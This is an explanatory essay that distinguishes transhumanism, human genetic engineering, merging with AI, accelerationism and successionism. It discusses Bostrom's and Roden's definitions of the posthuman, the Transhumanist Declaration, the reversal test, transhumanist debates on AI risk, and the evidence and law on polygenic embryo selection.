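# Transhumanism, genetic engineering, merging with AI and accelerationism: how they differ

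## What "posthuman" means and the questions that separate these views

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and capacities beyond present human limits. Four other positions and projects are closely related to it. Supporters of human genetic engineering want to use genetic tests to choose among IVF embryos, or to edit DNA in ways that children inherit. Others want to merge human minds with AI systems through brain implants, software copies of particular minds, or close everyday dependence. Accelerationists want faster technological and capitalist change and oppose attempts to steer or slow it. Successionists hold that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity.

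Supporters of transhumanism, genetic engineering, merging with AI and accelerationism disagree about who should become more than human, by what means, how fast, and whether humans need to survive the change. Outsiders often speak of these views as one movement. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, have even given seven such ideologies a joint acronym, TESCREAL. Some of the confusion starts with the word "posthuman", which their supporters share.

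### Posthuman, transhuman and related terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined "posthuman" twice. In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, a guide published by the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom (2003) used the word for possible future beings whose basic capacities exceed ours so radically that they are no longer unambiguously human by present standards. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defined a posthuman more precisely, as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (the ability to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. A 170-year-old woman in perfect health with an ordinary mind would be posthuman under the 2008 definition, though most people would still call her human.

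The broad definition is the useful one for comparing the five views because it covers both beings descended from humans and beings that somebody built. In Bostrom's FAQ, posthumans could be wholly synthetic AIs, enhanced software copies of human minds, or people who have accumulated many small augmentations. He also warns that the word does not imply that no humans remain. By 2008 he had some sympathy for dropping the term, since it "often causes more confusion than clarity".

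A transhuman is an intermediate form between human and posthuman. The futurist FM-2030 coined the term as shorthand for "transitional human", and his signs of being transhuman included prostheses, plastic surgery, androgyny and a globetrotting lifestyle. Bostrom doubts that any of these brings a person closer to posthumanity, and he finds the concept too vague to settle whether people today already qualify. A transhumanist is someone who advocates transhumanism, and few transhumanists claim to be transhuman.

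The substrate of a mind is the material it runs on, such as neurons or silicon. Mind uploading, which would reproduce a particular person's mind as software, is based on the assumption that a mind can survive a change of substrate. One commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was unwilling to rely on that assumption and refused to upload without first testing synthetic neurons in a way they could reverse.

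Bostrom's FAQ defines superintelligence as any intellect that can radically outperform the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. An uploaded human mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would be weakly superintelligent, because it would think the same kind of thoughts, only faster. A strong superintelligence would be smarter in kind, as a human is smarter than a dog no matter how fast the dog's brain runs. Most people now use the word only for AI, but the older usage could include people, and Bostrom reported that many transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves.

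Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its makers or users intend. Most AI companies aim for it. Some successionists think alignment is morally wrong, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a journalist's report from one of their gatherings. They argue that if AIs could become our moral superiors, humans have no right to bind them to human values.

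The philosopher David Roden offers a rival definition of the posthuman, based on independence. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) starts from the "Wide Human", the system of humans and the technology that they depend on and that depends on them. On this definition, something is posthuman if it or its ancestors came from that system and it now acts outside it, able to acquire purposes that humans did not set. A superintelligence aligned so that it only ever served human purposes would be posthuman by Bostrom's test but not by Roden's.

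Critical posthumanism, a school in the humanities, uses the same word to question the idea of "the human". Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, explains that "posthumanism" can mean talk about the posthuman or thought that comes after humanism, depending on which part of the word is stressed. He works on the second and criticizes humanists for setting humans radically apart from animals and technical objects, but he does not want to supersede humans. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, adds that the humanist ideal long treated women, enslaved people and others as less than fully human, and she faults transhumanists for passing over that history. Bostrom, in turn, uses the FAQ to criticize some authors for writing as though a new self-conception could make us posthuman, when the change would take radical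 modification of brains and bodies. Transhumanism and critical posthumanism both took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s and both regard the human as changeable, which helps explain why readers confuse them. Critical posthumanists say little about which technology should produce more capable beings, or how soon.

### Labels that answer different questions

Transhumanism is a view about what is worth wanting. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998, for instance, refers to "broadening human potential" by overcoming aging and involuntary suffering. Genetic engineering and merging with AI are means. Bostrom's FAQ lists genetic engineering and neural interfaces, along with anti-aging therapies, memory drugs and wearable computers, as ways a biological human might become posthuman. But people can use these technologies without sharing transhumanist goals. The FAQ lists cystic fibrosis, sickle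 cell anaemia and Huntington's disease as likely early targets of gene therapy, and parents can want a child free of Huntington's without any interest in posthumans.

Accelerationism is a view about how fast technology should advance, while successionism is about who should inherit the world. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* recounts how the media portrayed this as a fight between effective altruists, who wanted to slow progress toward human-level AI, and accelerationists, who wanted to speed it up.

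One person can therefore hold several of these views. A transhumanist might choose embryo selection for her children, want a brain implant for herself, and urge AI labs to move as fast as they can. Her neighbour might share all her hopes for human enhancement but want AI development to stop for twenty years, because he fears a catastrophe would prevent him from seeing them fulfilled.

The labels do leak into one another. In More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*|

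Max More's 1990 definition of transhumanism already includes the "acceleration" of the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. More adds that life-promoting values should guide the process. An accelerationist who trusts competition to find its own direction would reject that condition.

### Four questions to put to any view

These views differ on who becomes posthuman, by what means, how fast, who decides, and what must carry over from humanity. Two people who agree on one of these questions can disagree on all the others.

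Living people, their children or new machines could become posthuman. Bostrom's 2008 essay argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be very good *for us* to become posthuman. He points out that a person can accept the first claim and reject the second. In his example, someone alive today benefits at every stage. At first a bad knee heals and difficult reading gets easier, and by their 170th birthday they are inventing art forms that depend on new mental faculties. Anyone who cares only that very good lives exist would be just as satisfied with a world of flourishing machines, even if living humans got nothing from it.

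The choice of method limits who can benefit. Germline editing alters an egg, a sperm cell or an early embryo, so it affects people not yet born and, through them, their descendants. Somatic gene therapy alters cells in a patient's body and affects only that patient. Implants and uploading are for people who already exist. Building an AI from scratch need not change any human body or mind. Embryo selection does not directly benefit an adult who hopes to become posthuman.

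The pace of change affects who decides, since slow change leaves time for many separate choices, while fast change may leave the decision to whoever builds first. Transhumanists want individuals to decide. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* states their position that enhancements should be widely available, that people should have broad discretion over their own use of them, and that parents should normally have the right to choose them for their children-to-be. The paper argues against bioconservatives, who often favour broad bans because they fear that enhancement will undermine human dignity. Roden raises a difficulty for both camps. People could learn what posthumans are like only by making some, so the evidence would come after the decision, and the change might alter the standards people use to judge it.

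In the FAQ, Bostrom says that our aspirations and ideals, our experiences and the kinds of lives we lead must carry over, but human shape and the details of human biology need not. It is therefore odd that *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text of the pro-AI movement effective accelerationism (e/acc), presents having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" as a difference from transhumanism. *The discipline and the normative deficit*, a chapter on posthuman studies, offers a better dividing line: either humans were A and are now A+, so something persists and improves, or humans were A and are now not A, so something else has taken its place.

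Roden's extreme case of "not A" is an agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure and keep that ability afterwards. If mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer the one from the other, the agent could never work out what it would believe or want after a given change to itself. Concepts such as belief and desire would be useless to it, and humans, who understand one another through those concepts, could not interpret it. Roden admits that such a being may be impossible in a world like ours, but he uses it to loosen the assumption that any posthuman would be a recognisable person. An earlier paper, *Deconstruction and excision in philosophical posthumanism* (2010), argues that transhumanist principles such as personal autonomy might not apply to such beings at all, yet transhumanists cannot in good conscience ignore an outcome to which their own policies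 might lead.

### The five views compared

In the table, "Differ" marks a point on which holders of the same view disagree with one another.

| View | Who becomes posthuman? | By what means? | How fast, and who decides? | What must carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Living people who choose it, and children whose parents choose for them | Any that works: drugs, gene therapy, implants, uploading | Individuals decide. **Differ:** on pace, and on whether markets or public policy should secure access | Experiences, ideals and the freedom to shape one's life. **Differ:** on how sharp a break with humanity to seek |
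| Genetic engineering | Future children, if anyone; preventing a disease makes nobody posthuman | Embryo selection, germline editing | At the pace of human generations. **Differ:** on how much to leave to parents, and on enhancement as against treatment | Human birth and descent, by the nature of the method |
| Merging with AI | Living people | Brain-computer interfaces, uploading, everyday dependence on AI | No pace built in. **Differ:** on urgency | The person's own mind. **Differ:** on whether an upload would preserve it |
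| Accelerationism | No answer built in. **Differ:** on whether humans or machines come out ahead | Markets and technology, AI above all for e/acc | As fast as possible, with little central control. **Differ:** Vitalik Buterin's variant, d/acc, speeds up defensive and decentralising technologies first | **Differ:** some ask only that intelligence grow, others expect humans to share in the gains |
| Successionism | New machines | Building AI fit to take over | **Differ:** on haste, and on who may hand the world over | Human survival is not required. **Differ:** on which qualities the successor needs |

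Views within a single row can differ widely. Ferrando distinguishes libertarian transhumanists, who trust the free market to protect the right to enhancement, from democratic transhumanists, who want equal access because they expect the market to reserve enhancement for the rich. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls transhumanism "a distinctly schismatic discourse" and holds that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil contradict some of More's core tenets. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, transhumanists often claim the Enlightenment as their heritage and project a radical break from human history in the same arguments. Some successionists would maximise a single quantity such as intelligence, but a commenter on *Alignment and Succession* pointed out that replacing every human with a copy of the language model Claude 3 Opus would also be successionism, even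 though it wouldn't maximise anything.

### Forecasting an outcome and welcoming it

People can predict any of these outcomes or hope for it, and they do not always make clear which they are doing. Roden built his own position, which he calls speculative posthumanism, around this difference. It claims only that powerful nonhuman agents could arise from some technological process that humans begin. It leaves open whether those agents would be better than us, or even comparable to us in moral terms. Transhumanism, by contrast, is the ethical claim that enhancing capacities such as intelligence or empathy is a good idea. Roden calls it an "egregious mistake" to confuse the two, and a review of his book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews ranks the distinction among the most important he draws.

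Objections to posthumanity also divide into forecasts and value judgements. In a 2008 essay, Bostrom sorts them into five levels: that it cannot happen, that it would cost or risk too much, that it would harm society, that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, and that we could not benefit even if those lives were good. The first is purely a forecast, and the last two are value judgements. A critic who raises the last objection may therefore think posthumans are likely, a prospect that a critic who thinks them impossible has no reason to fear.

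Successionism makes it easy to confuse predicting an outcome with approving of it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critical essay, describes the ideology as presenting the replacement of humanity by AI as some mix of desirable, heroic and inevitable. The first two words express approval, while "inevitable" is a forecast. It can pass for approval because if nobody can prevent an outcome, nobody seems to be to blame for hastening it. That inference fails because even if replacement were certain, when and how it happened could still matter a great deal to the people alive at the time. A researcher who expects AI to displace humans and spends her career trying to prevent it shares the successionists' forecast but opposes their view.

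## Transhumanism: enhancement by choice

Transhumanists hope that people will become posthuman, and they want each person to decide whether to try. The emphasis on individual choice came later than the hope. Julian Huxley, the British biologist who proposed the name "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, wrote mainly about how humanity should develop as a species. Individual freedom was the main concern of Max More and Nick Bostrom, who did much to build the modern movement.

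### From Huxley to Humanity+

In *Transhumanism*, a 1957 essay reprinted in the journal Ethics in Progress in 2015, Huxley compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of "the business of evolution", without being consulted or able to refuse. He saw the job as realising human possibilities as fully as possible. His methods were less radical than gene editing or brain implants. He wanted better education, more beautiful towns and research into human nature, and he thought people could learn techniques of mystical experience much as they learn to dance.

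Huxley defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He also expected a new kind of existence, as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking Man, an extinct human relative. Anyone who holds both views has to explain how much man can change and still remain man, a problem Bostrom took up fifty years later.

Huxley was also a committed eugenicist from early in his career. Eugenicists wanted to improve a population's heredity by influencing who had children. Huxley's essay contains no breeding scheme, but it does say that "quality of people, not mere quantity" must be the aim, and it calls for a concerted policy against population growth. His other commitments give reason to suspect that by "quality" he meant heredity as well as education. He wanted humanity as a whole to transcend itself, not just scattered individuals. That fits badly with later transhumanism's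 emphasis on individual choice, because a policy for improving the whole species leaves little room for people who don't want to take part. Critics of designing children still worry that parents' free choices could together produce a eugenic result, even without such a policy.

The Extropians, who gathered around More in the 1990s, put the individual first. "Extropy" was their term for the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) told Extropians to work on transforming themselves rather than other people, and to decide for themselves how to change or whether to stay the same. He rejected central control by experts, arguing that no group of experts can understand a society of people as complex as the experts themselves. He preferred many simultaneous voluntary experiments.

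More also called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". A successionist could say the same, but More expected humans to take part in the next stage, evolving alongside their technology and eventually integrating it into themselves.

The movement's other main organisation was the World Transhumanist Association, which later renamed itself Humanity+. Bostrom cofounded it, according to Sorgner's *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* In *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), Bostrom rejected the assumption that human nature stays the same while societies redistribute wealth and refine their tools. Huxley had mostly wanted to draw out abilities that people already had, whereas Bostrom and More wanted to add new ones. Humanity+ publishes *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, which the designer Natasha Vita-More first wrote in 1983 and revised as recently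 as 2020. She calls aging a disease and treats augmentation of the body and brain as essential.

### The Transhumanist Declaration

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) is the closest thing the movement has to a common statement. Its 22 drafters included More, Vita-More and Bostrom. Others revised the text over the years, and the Humanity+ board adopted an eight-clause version in March 2009. The declaration also appeals to some religious believers. In *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration*, the Mormon Transhumanist Association counts it as one of its two official position documents.

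In its first two clauses, the Transhumanist Declaration envisions overcoming aging, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and our confinement to Earth, and states that most of humanity's potential is still unrealised. Clause 3 states that "although all progress is change, not all change is progress." It warns that new technologies, especially if people misuse them, could lead to the loss of most or even all of what we value, and that some of the ways this might happen are subtle.

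Clause 4 calls for research, careful thought about how to reduce risks and "expedite beneficial applications", forums for discussion, and "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". Such a social order must sometimes be able to stop a technology, so an accelerationist who opposes any steering of technology could not agree to it.

Clause 5 lists urgent priorities that deserve heavy funding: reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential), preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom. These priorities mostly concern safety and medicine. Under clause 6, policymakers should respect autonomy and individual rights, show solidarity with people everywhere, and consider future generations.

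In clause 7, the Transhumanist Declaration advocates the well-being of all sentience, including non-human animals and "any future artificial intellects". Sentience is the capacity to feel, so an AI that felt nothing would fall outside the clause however intelligent it was. The Declaration does not explain what should happen if the interests of artificial minds and humans conflict. A successionist could therefore accept clause 7, but would need a further argument that the good of the new minds outweighs the loss of the old ones. Clause 5 makes that argument harder, since it lists the preservation of life among the urgent priorities.

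Clause 8 favours giving individuals wide personal choice over "how they enable their lives", including through memory aids, life extension, reproductive technologies, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and other modifications. It offers AI companies little support for building a superintelligence, which is hardly a personal choice because it could affect everyone. Reproductive technologies are also an awkward fit, since parents make a choice that their child has to live with.

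### Becoming posthuman and staying the same person

The freedom to become posthuman is worth little to someone who would not survive the change. Bostrom tried to answer this worry in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*.

The three capacities in Bostrom's definition of a posthuman are broader than their names suggest. Healthspan includes staying mentally and physically productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as appreciating music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to situations and other people. The definition doesn't require posthumans to be happy or good, and Bostrom concedes that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

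He thinks most people want a longer healthy life more than they admit. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Later in the survey, 64% said living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and avoiding tobacco, alcohol and stress. He guesses that most people who claim no interest in a longer healthy life would take a pill that reliably gave them one.

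A few years earlier, in "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom had described the core value of transhumanism as the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living, with global security, technological progress and wide access as conditions for it. The 2008 essay defends the further claim that the people who explore these ways of living could themselves benefit.

Bostrom argues that people can become posthuman without losing their memories, goals, skills or personality. He is replying to the objection that if a man called Bloggs could turn into the composer Joseph Haydn, he might gain nothing, even if Haydn had the better life, because he would lose all of these. The easiest case is healthspan. If a scientist disabled the aging process in someone's cells while they slept, that person might fear dying if the procedure went wrong, but would have no reason to fear dying if it worked.

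The philosopher Walter Glannon objects that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, since memories and plans would not extend that far. Bostrom answers that he can easily think of projects that would take him several centuries, and that better memory would solve the problem of forgetting. He adds that, by Glannon's reasoning, it would also be undesirable for small children to grow up, because adults do not remember being small and small children do not plan decades ahead.

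Radical changes to intellect or emotion are harder, and for these Bostrom sets out seven conditions that together make the strongest case that the person survives:

- the change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- it happens gradually over a long period;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
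- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

Bostrom does not require all seven. He thinks we should judge technological change by no stricter standard than we apply to migration, a new career or a religious conversion. His main comparison is with growing up. An adult has vastly greater cognitive powers than an infant but has lost some abilities, such as learning a language without an accent. Nobody thinks this is a misfortune for the child. If humans normally matured into posthumans, he argues, we would think it a misfortune when someone didn't.

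The comparison is a good answer to the objection that great change must destroy a person, but it is weaker support for the idea that adults should want such change. An infant has no settled projects or marriage to lose. Parents have also grown up themselves and can vouch for the result, while nobody can yet vouch for being posthuman. Bostrom addresses the first difference by granting that if Bloggs were deeply committed to a wife who did not want him to become posthuman, the change might be bad for him overall. He treats this as an exception, since most people could keep their commitments and might even keep them better. He claims only that for most people now alive, *some* posthuman way of living could be good for them, and he sets aside the costs, risks and social effects of getting there.

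### The reversal test

Many people would still rather leave human abilities as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much of this reluctance comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, and most customers in each group chose to keep what they had. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% kept it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% kept it and only 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable service.

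To check for the same bias in debates about enhancement, Bostrom and Ord propose reversing the question. A critic might think that raising human intelligence would have bad long-term results, even if scientists developed a safe and affordable way to do it. Bostrom and Ord would ask this critic whether it would be good to *lower* intelligence instead. Almost everyone would say no. A critic who says no has to believe that our present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small step in either direction makes things worse.

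On a graph of how good the consequences are at each level of intelligence, peaks are the only points where a small increase and a small decrease both make things worse. Peaks are rare, so it would be a coincidence if humanity's current level were at one. A critic who thinks both changes would be bad therefore needs to explain why we are at a peak. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

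Critics of enhancement can sometimes explain why a trait should stay as it is. For example, evolution has probably set the ratio of heart size to body size about right. Bostrom and Ord doubt that the same argument works for intelligence, because modern life makes different demands from life on the savanna and food is now plentiful enough to support a brain that uses more energy. Critics can also point to the difficulty of switching, which may be why the United States has not adopted the metric system.

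They answer that objection with a second thought experiment. A poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, but a gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But if we should welcome the rise in intelligence here, it is hard to see why we should reject the same rise when it comes from enhancement alone.

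Risk is a more serious objection. Someone may agree that our present abilities are probably not at the best level and still fear that changing them could do great harm. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty covers unexpected gains as well as losses, and that a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, could never have foreseen music or literature. This is a fair point, but it does not answer the objection if the possible losses are much larger than the gains or impossible to undo. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

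Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Posthuman capacities are very large changes by definition, so the test is a good argument for modest enhancement but a much weaker one for becoming posthuman. Transhumanists could apply it again after each small step, but they would have to be willing to stop if they reached a peak. The test also doesn't answer people who think it wrong to select or alter children whatever the consequences, an objection Bostrom and Ord leave open.

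### Do transhumanists want gradual change?

Transhumanists may differ from accelerationists in wanting gradual change that preserves human values. The Declaration's call for careful deliberation supports this distinction, as do Bostrom's conditions, which include gradual change and the survival of a person's memories and basic desires.

But Bostrom's condition is about how fast one person changes, not how fast technology advances. Someone could spend fifty years transforming herself with devices that companies had rushed to market. Bostrom also cares less about the pace of a change than about what survives it. His example of the overnight treatment for aging shows that a sudden change can be harmless if it leaves the person intact.

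More was enthusiastic about speed. In *The Extropian Principles*, he wanted to use science to "accelerate our move from human to a transhuman or posthuman condition", and he favoured "surging ahead" over stagnation. But he also endorsed "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and described Extropians as "radical in intent but cautious in approach". He denied that Extropians pursue technological advance for its own sake. He valued speed because he expected it to bring longer and better lives, so evidence that a technology would end lives ought to count against it.

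More's *The Proactionary Principle*, which grew out of an Extropy Institute summit in 2004, puts the burden of producing that evidence on those who want restrictions. He was responding to the precautionary principle. One well-known version of it, the Wingspread Declaration, calls for precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. More thinks that such a rule, widely applied in the past, would have deprived us of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. He wants regulators to count the benefits that would be lost to a restriction, and to treat natural risks as seriously as technological ones.

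The proactionary principle permits proportionate restrictions when a harm is both severe and significantly probable. It also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. But More puts "known and proven threats" ahead of hypothetical ones, and immediate threats ahead of distant ones. This ordering works reasonably well for pesticides, where people can learn from early mistakes, but badly for a danger that could kill everyone the first time, because nobody could prove such a danger by waiting for an example. The ordering is also in tension with the Declaration, which More helped to draft and which makes existential risk an urgent priority.

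Some transhumanists have welcomed accelerationism itself. Giulio Prisco, a writer who has called himself an extropian since the 1990s, endorsed it in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). He wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" to extropy and was about everything the Extropians used to discuss, including biotechnology, mind uploading and space travel. He agreed that intelligence would eventually have to move to new physical substrates, and he wanted AI development without too much regulation.

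Prisco's endorsement had limits. He wrote only "Perhaps I will" about calling himself an e/acc, and joked that his taste for calm contemplation might make him a "slow/acc". He also wanted humans to expand into the solar system this century. One reader replied that he shared most of e/acc's goals but would not use the label because he disliked utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total well-being. Still, Prisco, a longtime transhumanist, had looked for reasons to reject e/acc and reported finding none, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that transhumanists as a group prefer to go slowly.

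### Transhumanists on AI risk

These differences have since become open disagreements about AI. In *The rise of AI beware binary thinking* (dw2blog, 2023), the futurist David Wood explained where he disagreed with More about AI's dangers. Wood called his position "Singularity Activism" and argued that people could steer how AI is built and used, though not easily. He did not want to stop all development of advanced AI or give up on its benefits.

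More has continued to argue against a pause. Reletter's listing of his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, carries his summary of a late 2025 post in which he rejects two analogies used by supporters of a pause: the fear before the first nuclear test that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. More argues that both cases involved small, controllable systems and quantifiable risks, whereas AI is "global, diffuse, and inherently uncertain". That is a reasonable point about how difficult a pause would be to enforce, but it gives no reassurance about the danger, since a risk that nobody can quantify may still be large.

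In January 2026, More, Vita-More, the researcher Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI. All four had been prominent on the Extropians' mailing list decades earlier. Yudkowsky once promoted superintelligence enthusiastically, but he now believes that building it with today's methods would lead to human extinction. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would consider the outcome a success if humanity survived, even if it included a conventional war.

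More replied that doing without advanced AI is dangerous too, because everyone now alive is dying of aging and AI might help prevent it. Yudkowsky demanded near-perfect safety, while other participants favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards. Some suggested that people might be safer if they enhanced their brains or merged with AI, but Yudkowsky was sceptical.

More and Yudkowsky both base their arguments on keeping living people alive. More counts the deaths that delay would allow, while Yudkowsky counts those that building superintelligence would cause. Mindplex's reviewer, a self-described member of the transhumanist camp, made the division look neater than it is by presenting the debate as one between transhumanists and "doomers". The reviewer was further from Huxley's "man remaining man" than either More or Yudkowsky. The reviewer thought the future belonged to artificial minds,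 and wanted humans to regard them as conscious persons and as "our mind children".

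## Genetic engineering: changing the next generation

The kind of human genetic engineering that now attracts money and controversy would change people who have not yet been born, whereas More and Yudkowsky were arguing about people already alive. Most of the people involved talk about disease, height or exam results rather than posthumans.

### How the techniques work

Embryo selection starts with ordinary IVF. A clinic fertilises several eggs, grows the embryos for about five days, takes a few cells from each and sends them to a laboratory that reads their DNA. Clinics have long used such tests to find embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes, or with a single faulty gene such as the one behind cystic fibrosis. Polygenic screening is newer and covers conditions and traits that depend on many genes. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical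 care*, a review of the debate, lists diabetes, psychiatric conditions, height and educational attainment among them.

To build a polygenic score, researchers compare the DNA of very large numbers of people, look for variants associated with a trait, and add up their estimated effects, each of which is tiny. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) gives height as an example. A typical variant changes height by about a millimetre or less, but a score built from some 12,000 places in the genome has a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of about 4 centimetres. The parents see the scores and choose an embryo. Nobody alters any DNA, so the same couple could have had the same child by chance.

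Iterated selection would repeat this process without waiting for each generation to grow up. A laboratory would take stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, fertilise those eggs, score the new embryos and start again. Only an embryo from the last round would go into a womb. Selecting repeatedly from a few embryos achieves more than selecting once from many. The best of 10 random draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 only 3.24. Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation in a single round.

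Unlike embryo selection, germline editing changes an embryo's DNA. A scientist injects editing molecules into a fertilised egg, ideally before it first divides, so that every later cell inherits the change, including the future child's eggs or sperm. CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known tool, cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. Newer tools called base editors change a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. If an edit reaches only some of the embryo's cells, the embryo becomes a mosaic, and nobody can predict which tissues will carry the change.

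### What is in use and what is against the law

Of these techniques, only embryo selection is on sale. Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus all offer polygenic screening, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, an opinion piece that calls for regulation. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026), Nucleus says it can check embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence. American law lets parents act on such predictions, but many other countries allow embryo testing only to prevent serious disease. Britain's fertility regulator approves tests condition by condition, and clinics there may not choose an embryo by its polygenic score.

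Iterated selection remains experimental. Scientists have bred mice from lab-made eggs and sperm, but the human version is still a research project.

Seventy countries prohibit germline editing by law, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). The United States prohibits using it to make babies, and Congress has long barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. Scientists may still edit embryos for research in many places, usually for no more than 14 days after fertilisation. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he said he had edited with CRISPR to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

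A few countries, including Britain and Australia, permit one kind of heritable change, called mitochondrial replacement. It lets a woman with faulty mitochondrial DNA (a small set of genes outside the cell nucleus) have a child with healthy mitochondria from a donor. Origin Genomics, an American start-up, hopes to offer it in the United States if legislators agree.

### How much can parents gain by choosing?

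The likely benefit of choosing the best-scoring of n embryos follows from a short formula:

expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × standard deviation of the trait × √(variance explained ÷ 2)

"Variance explained" is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts. The formula halves it because parents are choosing among sibling embryos, and only roughly half of the genetic variation in a population occurs within families.

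IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, half of that is 5%, and the square root of 0.05 is about 0.22. With ten embryos, the expected gain is therefore 1.54 × 15 × 0.22, or about 5 points over an embryo picked at random.

Published estimates differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about the score. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) put the gain from selecting one embryo in ten at 11.5 IQ points, which fits the formula only if the score explains about half of all the variance in IQ. No score came close to that at the time, but the paper's abstract still forecast effects that were "significant (but likely not drastic)" over the next 50 years. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the upper limit for one in ten at 9 points, based on an estimate that common DNA variants explain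 a third of the variance. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) used existing scores and put the gain at about 2.5 points for a typical cycle with five viable embryos, and about 3 with ten.

In September 2026, Nucleus made a much larger claim, announcing that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The 14 points are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who skipped the test would not normally end up with the lowest-scoring embryo, so the fair comparison is with an average one. The company's own whitepaper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points.

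| Estimate | Variance explained | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | about 3.5% (implied by the formula) | about 3 points |
| Worked example | 10% | about 5 points |
| Nucleus | about 19% | about 7 points |
| Gwern's upper limit | 33% | about 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | about 50% (implied by the formula) | 11.5 points |

Nucleus's arithmetic is sound, but its 19% figure is open to doubt. The company measured how well its score predicted results on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning among about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large research database. The 19% includes an adjustment for that test's unreliability.

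Using siblings was the right method because well-off families pass on both genes and advantages, so a score can pick up variants that are common among the well-off but do nothing for ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains why companies should therefore check whether the higher-scoring of two siblings does better. The historian Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. Using 15% in the formula instead of 5% would overstate the gain by about 70%. Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, claims in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* that its own predictors have passed tests within families and outperform everything else on the market.

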